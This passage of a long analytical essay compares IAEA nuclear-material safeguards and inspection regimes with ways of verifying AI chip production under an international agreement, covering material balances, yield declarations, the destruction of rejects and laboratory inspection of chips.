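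They give no count of the problems that inspectors found and instruments missed, but Karlsruhe provides one example. The operator there was filtering its samples, which no instrument would have detected because a filtered sample gives a normal reading. Karlsruhe was also small enough for inspectors to learn which activities were routine and which to ask about. Several times, inspectors used their notes from the plant's charts to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's declarations.

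Under the standard safeguards agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) and usually known as INFCIRC/153, inspectors can examine the accounts, make their own measurements and check the calibration of instruments. They can also watch the operator take and analyse samples, and obtain duplicate samples.

Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask if they want a tank emptied. On routine inspections they have access only to the records and to places agreed in advance. The state can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest, as long as this doesn't delay them. It can also ask for a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, which in principle lets inspectors check what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

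### Checking that the plant matches its drawings

In design information verification, inspectors compare a plant with the design the state has declared. They do this when the plant is new and periodically afterwards. The IAEA keeps the right to do so until it has verified that the plant is decommissioned. In the early years, operators did not have to submit the design until six months before start-up, when the building was already finished.

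The IAEA saw preliminary drawings of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant much earlier, but Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors still could not check every relevant feature. The inspectors checked the most important features completely and the least important at random, at a low rate, much as they graded the calibrations of the plant's vessels.

Random checks are much weaker for pipes than for fuel rods, because a diverter has to falsify many rods but might need just one undeclared pipe to draw solution from a tank. If inspectors checked a random fifth of the pipes, they would have a 20 percent chance of finding that pipe. The inspectors were therefore right to prioritize the critical pipe runs, which they traced and documented.

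The checks also have to come early. The flaw in the input tank's pressure readings emerged during cold commissioning, when the plant was running without radioactive material. Cutting away the sheaths that caused it was slow and expensive, but radiation would have made the job far harder after start-up. If the flaw had remained and made every batch of dissolved fuel look 0.5 percent too small (an invented figure), the plant's records would have omitted about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, or five significant quantities.

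A verified design can change after the inspectors leave. Someone could add a pipe before the builders close a cell, so inspectors re-examined randomly chosen cells just before closure. Even so, they did not always maintain continuity of knowledge. In theory they could recheck some of the critical pipes, but only with great difficulty.

The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, developed a laser scanner to help with this. It records the inside of a cell in three dimensions so that a later scan can show whether anything has changed. In 2009 the scanner still needed modification before inspectors could use it in areas that had become contaminated since the first scan, where a hidden change would be hardest to find by other means.

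Good records matter even more because the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors, changes continually. Five different people headed the agency's Rokkasho project between 1991 and 2006.

### How much inspection the agreement allows

Once a plant is running, the IAEA has to decide how often inspectors should be there. At Karlsruhe, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. The Tokai reprocessing plant had one on each of three daily shifts, which would come to 1,095 person-days over a full year, not counting the extra inspectors for monthly checks.

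INFCIRC/153 sets a ceiling on routine inspection. For a plant that handles more than 5 kilograms of plutonium, the yearly maximum is:

person-days = 30 × √E

E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput at nominal capacity, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For most enriched uranium, the effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, and even a short visit counts as a full person-day. The ceiling for a plutonium plant is never less than 450 person-days.

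With a throughput of 8,000 kilograms, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a ceiling of 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700 person-days of inspection a year, a little over seven a day. Keeping two inspectors on each of three daily shifts would use 2,190 of these and leave about 490, or fewer than 14 for each of the 36 annual interim checks. A monthly check at PFPF, the much smaller fuel plant at Tokai, took 14 person-days. The inspectors on shift could do some of this work, but the yearly inventory would also need staff.

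Because of the square root, the ceiling becomes tighter as plants grow:

| Plutonium a year | Ceiling in person-days | Person-days per significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg (Karlsruhe) | 520 | 14 |
| 1,000 kg | 949 | 8 |
| 8,000 kg (Rokkasho) | 2,683 | 3 |

When a plant's output rises tenfold, so does the number of fuel rods to check, but the ceiling on inspection effort rises only by a factor of 3.2. A state and the IAEA can agree to raise it if the agency's board finds this reasonable. In practice, the IAEA also plans its effort around shutdowns and the number of inspectors it has.

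The ceiling would have pushed the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards towards unattended systems even at a less remote site. But they did not intend the instruments to replace inspectors completely. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) still cites the plant as an example of a facility where the IAEA maintains a continuous presence. The plant has not yet reached full production, so it is uncertain how many inspectors it will need then.

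### Declarations in a mailbox

Plants that make ordinary reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium handle a great many items that are each of little use to a bomb-maker. An early study by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory in the United States found that verifying the whole flow of material through them could take a great deal of inspection effort. The IAEA's alternative is the short-notice random inspection, which works like this:

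1. The operator regularly posts declarations of new items, such as cylinders of uranium or finished fuel assemblies, to an electronic mailbox. It does this before it knows whether inspectors will come.
2. It keeps each item available for an agreed time.
3. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, open the mailbox and measure a sample of the items.
4. From the results, they draw a statistical conclusion about the items they did not measure, including those from periods without a visit.

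The first step must come before the third, because an operator that could write its declaration after learning of a visit would only have to be truthful on inspection days. For the same reason, the mailbox must prevent the operator from changing an entry later. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* reports that the main elements of the procedure were practical in a trial at a uranium fuel plant.

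Random visits are more likely to coincide with false entries when the entries are spread over many weeks. Suppose the operator makes false entries in 10 of 50 working weeks, and inspectors visit in 8 weeks chosen at random. The chance that at least one visit falls in a week with false entries is 86 percent. If the operator puts all its false entries in one week, the chance is only 16 percent. The inspectors must also pick a false item and measure it well enough to notice. A diverter might need only one week, because the roughly 940 rods that contain a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium would fill only about four large assemblies.

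Surprise visits also help guard against borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can instead inspect several plants at once, but that takes more inspectors.

INFCIRC/153 normally requires a week's notice for routine inspections at low-enriched uranium plants and 24 hours at plutonium plants. It also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections unannounced. But whenever practicable, the agency is supposed to tell the state the general periods when it expects to inspect, which reduces the surprise.

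Surprise visits are possible even at plants with commercial secrets to protect. At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice. They look around, take samples and measure radiation under rules designed to protect the technology. One of their tasks is to check that the plant is not secretly enriching uranium to a higher level.

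Mailbox declarations can't reveal material the operator never declared. Curtis and colleagues worry that a fuel plant could process undeclared uranium and clear it away between the notice and the inspectors' entry. The declarations would all still be correct, and environmental samples would not reveal the undeclared uranium if it had the usual enrichment.

They suggest placing a camera and a radiation sensor at the entrance to the furnace that hardens the pellets. The IAEA could then count the trays going in and compare the total with the declared output and scrap. This would address the problem directly, but they expect the cost to discourage its use. Inspectors would face the same problem at a fab that processed undeclared wafers.

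### From monthly checks to random visits at PFPF

Plutonium is more sensitive, so random inspections of it have to work without allowing more time for detection. The IAEA began simplifying its inspections in Japan in 2004, after its favourable finding for the country. The agency's advisory group recommended keeping the one-month detection goal for most fresh MOX but supported making inspections less predictable.

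In March 2007 the IAEA and Japan agreed on the concept of random checks at PFPF, which its operator had proposed, as part of a plan for the whole Tokai site. Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, and a presentation by Asano and colleagues give the details:

| | Scheduled monthly checks | Planned random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a year | 11 | Fewer than 10 |
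| Inspectors' effort per check | 14 person-days over two days | 2 person-days in one day |
| Total effort a year | 154 person-days | About 20 person-days |
| Notice | Date known well in advance | 30 minutes |
| Production stops for | 22 days a year | 0 days |
| Material checked | Whole plant | Randomly chosen area, excluding holdup and waste |

The plan would save about 134 person-days a year, or 87 percent of the effort spent on interim checks. Inspectors would still need about 30 person-days for the yearly inventory, so their total would fall from about 184 to 50. Both totals are far below the ceiling of at least 949 person-days for a plant that can process a tonne of plutonium a year. The operator would gain even more. It had been spending more than twice as many person-days supporting the inspectors' work as the inspectors spent themselves, and it would get back 22 days of production,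 about one working month.

In return, the operator would declare its material more often, for example once a week, and the inspectors would run near-real-time accountancy just as often. Unattended instruments would monitor movements between stages of production and send their data to the inspectors' office.

The operator had never had an inspection while the plant was running, so it planned the morning of one in detail. Inspectors would give notice at 8:30. Within 20 minutes, the operator would hand over a list of all items and say which ones it planned to move that day. The inspectors would choose their sample by 9:00, when material normally starts moving.

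The inspectors would first measure any selected items that were about to go into a glove box, and the plant could start processing these about half an hour later. If a selected item was already in a glove box, portable cameras would monitor the box until work on the item was finished and the inspectors could measure it.

Nagatani and colleagues write that the plan improves efficiency without making safeguards less effective. The claim needs some scrutiny, because they work for the operator and the figures predate the rehearsals. Even with ten random visits over 250 working days, there is about a 40 percent chance that none falls in a given month, so the one-month goal would depend heavily on the weekly accounts and the instruments.

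The fixed notification time is another weakness. If notice always came at 8:30, an operator that had heard nothing by 9:00 would know that no notice was coming that day. The operator would also prepare its list after receiving notice, whereas a mailbox declaration is made beforehand. It would have only twenty minutes to invent a consistent set of false figures, and the weekly declarations would limit what it could change, but a list posted the evening before would be safer.

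Leaving out holdup is harder to justify at this plant, because 70 kilograms of plutonium once built up in its glove boxes. Inspectors would check holdup only at the yearly inventory and between production campaigns. Measuring it during a short visit to a running plant would be difficult, since the boxes would also contain material in process. But the plan would leave longer gaps between holdup checks.

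### What each regime is likely to miss

The chance that a random visit finds something depends on how long the evidence lasts. With ten visits in 250 working days, evidence that lasts one day has a 4 percent chance of coinciding with a visit. The chance rises to about 59 percent for evidence that lasts a month and 95 percent for three months. Random visits are therefore useful for detecting a false inventory that the operator has to maintain, but poor at catching a brief transfer through an undeclared pipe.

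Resident inspectors are more likely to be on site during a brief transfer, but to notice it they have to be in the right place and recognise what they see. Two people on a shift can't watch every building at Rokkasho. The operator can learn their habits, and inspectors who work with the same staff every day may become too ready to accept their explanations. Rotating inspectors reduces this risk but also removes people who know what normal operation looks like.

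Random visits probably deter more per day of inspection than scheduled ones. Under PFPF's monthly schedule, a diverter could have borrowed material or repaired the accounts in time for a known date. With random visits, the diverter would have to be ready every working morning. A resident inspector deters because they might walk in at any hour, day or night.

A random visit is weakest between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Curtis and colleagues list several ways a plant could prolong this period. The inspectors may have to wait for a state official, attend safety training or have their bodies scanned for radioactivity. Guards may not have been told about the visit, or the operator may report contamination in the area the inspectors want to see. Any of these reasons can be genuine, which makes deliberate delay hard to prove. At a remote site, the inspectors' arrival in town could also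 give the visit away.

Inspectors who are already inside avoid most of these delays, so it makes sense to combine the two methods at a large plant, as the safeguards approach for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant does. But Ehinger and Johnson call Rokkasho's inflexible sampling system "a definite handicap" for random sampling at short notice. The operator also needs the inspectors' schedule to run the system, so it can learn which tanks they will check before they take any samples.

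## Counting chip output as a material balance

Inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant measure plutonium because they can't count it. At a chip plant they could count nearly everything, since wafers and chips are separate objects. They could use the same material balance, but every term would be a whole number, so the difference between the recorded and actual inventory should be exactly zero. The hard part would be finding out how many of the chips work.

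### From wafer to finished chip

A fab receives blank silicon wafers 30 centimetres across and spends weeks or months building circuits on them. A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, and each die can become a chip or part of one. Machines test every die, cut the wafer apart and pick out the dies that work. A packaging plant then mounts these beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the processor. After a final test, the package is ready to ship.

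Several companies in several countries usually share this work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Each site would be its own material balance area, and the number of items one company ships should match the number the next receives.

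A hypothetical batch illustrates the balance. Each wafer holds 62 large dies, each package contains five HBM stacks, and the yield is 70 percent at the die test and 97 percent in packaging.

| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1,020 blank wafers | 1,000 finished wafers | 20 scrapped wafers |
| Die test | 62,000 dies | 43,400 working dies | 18,600 rejected dies |
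| Packaging and final test | 43,400 dies, 217,000 HBM stacks | 42,098 finished chips | 1,302 failed packages |
| Shipment | 42,098 chips | 40,000 shipped chips | 2,098 chips in store |

Most of the errors in nuclear accountancy, such as those from material sticking to pipes, evaporation, and tank calibration, have no equivalent in counting chips. Manufacturers can mark each wafer with a code, identify a die by its wafer and position, and give each package a serial number. Inspectors could then look for a particular missing item as well as a wrong total, and a plant could not fill a gap by borrowing chips from another plant. The error in a chip count also doesn't have to grow with the plant's output, as it does at Rokkasho. Doubling a fab's output doubles the number of records to check but doesn't make each record less certain.

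Some bookkeeping problems remain. Fabs run test wafers that never become chips, and they can polish used wafers and process them again, so the number of blank wafers delivered won't match the number finished. Many dies are also between the fab and the customer at any time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that a wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip made from it is sold. According to its *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the dies for about 600,000 TPUs would be in that ten-week gap. Inspectors closing a balance would have to know where each batch was, or they could count it twice or miss it.

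Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes enough data for a crude material balance. Its annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold in 2025. From the growth rates in the same report, Epoch AI calculated that the company produced about 25,000 units and sold about 38,900 in 2024. Over the two years, Cambricon sold about 3,700 more units than it made. The difference presumably came from older stock, and an inspector would want a count of that stock from the end of 2023. The sales totals also combine data-centre chips with small, cheap ones, so they are of little use for tracking AI chips until someone separates the two.

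### Yield in place of measurement error

In a nuclear balance, neither side knows exactly how much plutonium there is. In a chip balance, the maker knows the yield and the inspectors don't. Epoch AI uses yields to work out how many wafers a given number of chips required. The same formula, turned round, gives the output:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

This version applies to chips with one die each. Die yields for the most advanced processes are typically 50 to 85 percent. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect. Inspectors who counted 1,000 wafers perfectly would therefore know only that the wafers held between 31,000 and 52,700 working dies.

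Suppose a chipmaker processes 1,000 wafers with 62 dies each and declares a die yield of 65 percent when the true yield is 70 percent. The understatement would hide 3,100 working dies. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 340,000. At 62 dies per wafer, the same understatement would hide about a million working dies.

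A false yield acts like a wrongly calibrated tank, because it removes the same share of every wafer from the count and the error never averages out. Statistical tests help only a little. Page's test could flag a sudden drop in the declared yield, but not a yield understated from the first wafer. Inspectors would also find it hard to judge what the yield should be, because it usually rises as engineers correct the faults in a new process, and a dishonest maker could declare a slower improvement.

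### Destroying the rejects

Inspectors can avoid arguing about yield if they count the rejects too. In the example, a maker that declares a 65 percent yield has to hand over 21,700 rejected dies for destruction. It has only 18,600, so it must either destroy 3,100 good dies to make up the difference or explain the shortfall.

A draft treaty already contains a rule of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out terms for a halt, led by the United States and China, to the development of AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Under the draft, broken, defective and surplus AI chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy them unsupervised or salvage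 parts from them without permission. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, so it isn't clear whether the rule covers dies rejected before packaging. It would need to, because the die test produces more rejects than any other step.

Treating rejects as working chips is reasonable because "defective" is partly a commercial judgement. Makers often switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest as a slower product. A die that fails the standard for one product could still be useful in a secret data centre. Engineers also need some rejects to find out what went wrong. The draft's rule would let them keep these, but the chips would stay on the inventory.

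A maker could also hand over fakes, such as blank pieces of silicon cut to the right size. If 3,100 of the 21,700 were fakes, inspectors who examined 21 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 16 were fakes, they would have to examine about 3,700. It would be better to start supervising earlier, while the cut dies are still on a sheet of adhesive film. A machine picks the working dies off the sheet. A camera could then photograph the dies left behind, and inspectors could compare them with the test results for that wafer before anyone tipped the rejects into a bin.

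Failed packages probably need the closest supervision. When packaging fails, the maker discards the die and the memory together. If the packaging plant in the example declared a yield of 95 percent instead of 97, it could keep 868 finished chips. That is fewer than the 3,100 hidden dies, but the chips would be ready to use, while the dies would still need memory.

### Memory, packaging and test records

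Because a die needs memory, deliveries of HBM provide a second count. Turning the 3,100 hidden dies into chips would take 15,500 HBM stacks. If the memory makers reported every stack they delivered, inspectors could add up the stacks in finished chips, failed packages and storage, and see whether any were missing. According to its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI does a similar check from outside, testing its estimates of chip sales by comparing the components they imply with what the industry could supply.

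HBM is a better check than wafers because AI chips use most of it, and it has far fewer other uses that could hide undeclared production. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers bought about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025. They also used about 87 percent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method for virtually all high-end AI chips. But other buyers got 90 percent of the advanced wafers, with many going to Apple, and a few thousand undeclared AI wafers would be easy to hide among those.

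Inspectors would do better to count packages than to rely on packaging capacity, which sets only a ceiling on output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025, which left hardly any room for secret chips, but only 84 percent by the end of the year. The capacity itself is also uncertain, with analysts putting it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

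Test records are more precise. A maker can't know that a hidden die works without testing it, so the number of dies tested should match the number made, and every declared reject should have a record of the test it failed. The plant keeps these records itself, as it did the charts at Karlsruhe, but to cheat it would have to forge several sets that match.

All these checks are strongest when the companies are in different countries. A Taiwanese fab would have trouble persuading a South Korean memory maker to falsify its delivery records, but a government whose own companies made the dies, the memory and the packages could order all of them to falsify their records so that they match.

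China is building such a supply chain, but memory is still its weak point. Epoch AI finds that the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. The stockpiles also make HBM a less reliable check on chip output, because inspectors can't compare output with deliveries unless they know how much memory was already in stock.

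### Where to put the counters

Inspectors would not need to follow wafers around the fab. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same machines many times, and the sequence is a trade secret. Inspectors could treat the whole production floor as a separate balance area, which the standard nuclear agreement allows around sensitive steps, and put unattended counters where items cross its boundary or change hands:

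- where blank wafers enter the fab
- where finished wafers leave it in closed carriers
- where HBM arrives at the packaging plant
- where rejected dies and failed packages leave for destruction
- where finished chips leave the final test

At each point, a camera could read the codes. A scale could check that a closed carrier held the right number of wafers, much as the canister station at Rokkasho combines a camera with a load cell. Carriers deserve particular attention because one commonly holds 25 wafers, or about 1,085 working dies in the example.

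Even rare errors in reading chip codes add up in a count of millions. The Springfields trial had no errors in 1,361 readings, but that result is compatible with an error rate of about 0.2 percent, or some 2,200 errors in a million chips. Inspectors could resolve most of these errors by reading the code again, provided the chip was still there.

The statistics of near-real-time accountancy would matter less in such a system, because inspectors who know which serial number is missing don't have to wait for a trend to reveal a loss. They should still close the balance often, because a chip is easier to trace a day after it disappears than a year after.

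They would depend much more on unbroken custody from the wafer to the data centre. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Huawei got around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. This could have happened even if TSMC had counted every die correctly, because the failure was over who ended up with them.

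Finished chips are also diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The group says this is almost certainly an undercount.

### How many missing chips would matter?

A chip agreement would need something like the IAEA's significant quantity. Scher and colleagues offer a candidate in their draft, which requires any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

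They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many and because smaller sets would be even harder to find. The number also fits the draft's limits on the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs of more than 10²² operations need approval and monitoring, and those of more than 10²⁴ are banned. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

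As with plutonium, the quantity that matters depends on how soon inspectors would notice the loss. If the work could be divided perfectly, more chips would reach the banned amount sooner:

| Missing chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned amount |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 32 | 1 year |
| 390 | 1 month |
| 1,670 | 1 week |

If inspectors could count on finding missing chips within a month, they might accept a significant quantity of about 390 chips. But they could notice that a chip is missing and still not find it, and a hidden chip can keep working for years. The significant quantity would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms would let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possible lower threshold.

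Sixteen H100-equivalents are a tiny share of what the industry makes. Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, so seven TPUs would exceed the threshold. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents are one part in 500,000 of a year's TPU output, while a significant quantity at Rokkasho is one part in a thousand of the plant's annual throughput. A 1 percent error in the annual TPU count would be 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 5,000 sets of 16.

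An exact count of serial numbers could in principle meet even this goal. Detecting falsified items is much harder, because inspectors can physically examine only a sample. Suppose a plant declares a million chips, each equal to one H100, and some are dummies standing in for chips it has diverted. By the sampling formula used at fuel plants, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy requires the following checks:

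| Dummies among a million chips | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 171,000 |
| 390 | about 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 300 |

Other methods can help detect diversions of more than about 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably locate centres of that size, but they are unsure about centres with 1,000 chips and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. It therefore seems sensible to account for every serial number but design the physical checks to detect a loss of a few hundred chips. Smaller substitutions could escape detection, though a diverter who repeated them would risk discovery each time.

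### Proposals for monitoring production

Under a separate article of the MIRI draft, monitoring of chip production would begin when companies fabricate the processors and the HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are installed in a declared facility. Governments would update their registers of monitored chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A plant would have to stop making AI chips if nobody could track its output, which would give its owner a strong reason to cooperate. IAEA inspectors have no power to stop production at a fuel plant on those grounds.

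The draft leaves the monitoring methods to another unwritten annex, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, the treaty let inspectors continuously watch the perimeter and gates of places that had made such missiles. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and, in some cases, X-ray them, but they could not enter the trucks or the plant. This protected the plant's secrets, which a chipmaker would welcome. But it relied on missiles being too big to leave without a truck, whereas a chip fits in a pocket. Watching the gates of a fab would mean searching people and parcels, so verification would have to rely more on the material balance inside.

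*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Global Compute Supply Registry. Chipmakers and fabs would report how many high-performance chips they made, with the specifications and sales records. A chain of custody would then record who held each chip and its declared use. The paper says tracking schemes like these should have penalties for failing to report, and audits or automated reporting to check the figures. It also suggests that an international body, possibly modelled on the IAEA, coordinate declarations and inspections.

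A registry would be useful, but inspectors would still have to check it against the physical chips, just as they check an operator's books against the material in nuclear safeguards. An auditor who compared production with sales would miss 3,100 good dies recorded as rejects, because neither figure would include them.

Without inspections inside the fab, an agreement would have to rely largely on the yield the maker reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes continuous monitoring of fabs with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, partly to check that a fab has the capacity it claims. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs. But only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include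 fab inspections, while seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of nuclear material that a plant submits. It supplies the closing inventory in a material balance. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the chips, memory and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its near-term feasibility as low, because no central body exists that could require companies to submit such lists. This obstacle, which is more institutional than technical, would also apply to fabs, although there are far fewer fabs than data centres. Krawec gives a high rating to a shared database of public information, which researchers could build without anyone's permission.

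### How far outside estimates disagree

Public information already supports rough counts of chip output. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts, prices and press reports, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Its Nvidia figures are among the best. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15 percent below Nvidia's own figure of 3 million.

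Nvidia's chief executive had actually said 6 million, because he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. If an agreement didn't define its unit, its count could be wrong by a factor of two even if no one cheated. Reports about Huawei mix units in the same way. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips, and up to 1.6 million dies across the product line.

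Estimates for Huawei disagree much more. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, Bernstein at 700,000 and SemiAnalysis at 805,000. The lowest figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, which could explain some of the gap. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mostly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. Estimates like these could expose a very large lie, but they are far too imprecise to detect a few thousand missing chips.

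An agreement's opening inventory would also be poorly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 4.5 million could not be traced to a named owner. Even a perfect count of new production would not account for the untraced chips.

### Fabs outside the count

A material balance at declared plants can't reveal an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Such a fab also needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible if simpler chips are enough for dangerous AI, though even then a fab should be easier to find than the data centre using its chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes monitoring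 for the construction of new advanced fabs. This monitoring would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasted.

A wafer count can also miss AI chips made at a well-known fab. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei is building its own fabs, some of them not under export controls. It also estimated the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at 45,000 or more wafers a month by the end of 2025, and expected Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 of them. If SMIC declared the other 25,000 or more as phone processors, counting the wafers would not verify this.

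## Checking chips and getting access to the plants that make them

To check a claim that wafers hold phone processors, inspectors would have to look at some of the chips. They would also have to look at a sample from any crate of finished AI chips, because some could be dummies.

Phone processors are easier to distinguish from AI chips, at least before the wafer is cut. Only 62 AI dies fit on a wafer in the earlier example because each covers about 800 square millimetres. A phone processor covers about 100, so about 600 fit, and an inspector could tell the two wafers apart by eye. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips also stand out by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, although they concede that a chip's function is hard to judge from outside. A maker could defeat the visual check by splitting an AI processor into several small dies and joining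 them in one package, in which case inspectors would need a laboratory to tell the chips apart.

### What a laboratory can learn from one chip

The cheapest test is to run the chip. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, can multiply two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices in about nine milliseconds, which a dummy could not do. A slow result is much weaker evidence, because a maker can throttle a fast chip through its firmware (the software built into it) or permanently disconnect parts of it. Electrical tests therefore establish only a chip's minimum performance, so they can expose a dummy but not an AI chip disguised as something weaker.

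*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to catch false performance figures for a new chip. Inspectors could get a rough estimate by comparing it with a known chip. For a precise figure, they could take the chip apart to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

Imaging can reveal circuits that a chip's maker has switched off. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) reviews the available methods. Ordinary X-rays show the size of a die inside its package but little of the circuitry, because silicon is nearly transparent to them. A more powerful X-ray method can map the transistors without damage, but it needs a radiation source the size of a building.

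Huang's method shines infrared light through the back of the silicon, and a modified consumer camera records the reflection from the metal next to the transistors. The smallest details visible are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which is too coarse to show single logic gates but fine enough to identify and measure blocks of memory. The repeated computing blocks of an AI processor should also be visible, whether or not they are switched on.

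Each picture needs an exposure of several seconds. If each covered a square 8 millimetres wide, an AI die would need about 16 pictures, or a minute or two. But Huang demonstrated the method on much smaller and older chips, and it works only while the back of the silicon is uncovered, so inspectors would have to take their pictures before the maker fitted a lid.

The most thorough method destroys the chip. Technicians remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the declared design. The industry already does this to investigate faults and to gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits. Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. If each pixel covered 5 nanometres and the microscope recorded 10 million pixels a second (invented but plausible figures), photographing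 one layer of an AI die would take 37 days.

They suggest saving time by grinding many copies down to different layers and scanning them all at once. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, destroying 100 finished chips would cost $3.1 million, though bare dies would be much cheaper. Finishing in those 37 days would also require 100 microscopes. Examining one part of the chip is far more practical. At the same scanning rate, a 1-square-millimetre block containing a declared security feature would take a little over an hour per layer.

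Even a perfect set of pictures only shows that the chip matches the declared layout. Inspectors also have to confirm that the layout does what the maker says. They could trace the circuits from the pictures or rerun the design software, but that software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design. Baker and colleagues list this check among the unsolved research problems.

The laboratory wouldn't have to be inside the fab. Rokkasho's is on site largely because plutonium samples are slow and awkward to ship. Chips are easy to ship, so one laboratory could serve several fabs. A laboratory that only ran and photographed chips would threaten few secrets, since competitors can already buy most AI chips and take them apart. The design files are more sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosing them might do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly taken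 much of the leading designs already, but this is unlikely to reassure chipmakers.

The two inspectorates at Rokkasho work in the same rooms. Rival states could keep their measurements more separate, because a test bench for chips is small enough for each side to bring its own. Each side could also mix in reference chips it had bought on the open market, to check that the other was reporting its results honestly.

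### Why one good chip says little about the next

Unlike a millilitre from a well-stirred tank, a single chip can't represent the rest. If the maker has replaced one chip in a thousand, testing one of the other 999 reveals nothing about the replacement.

The consequences depend on how many chips the laboratory can afford to examine. Here are the chances of finding at least one altered chip in a batch of a million, if the test always recognises one:

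| Altered chips in a million | 30 chips taken apart | 3,000 chips run on a test bench |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | Almost 100% |
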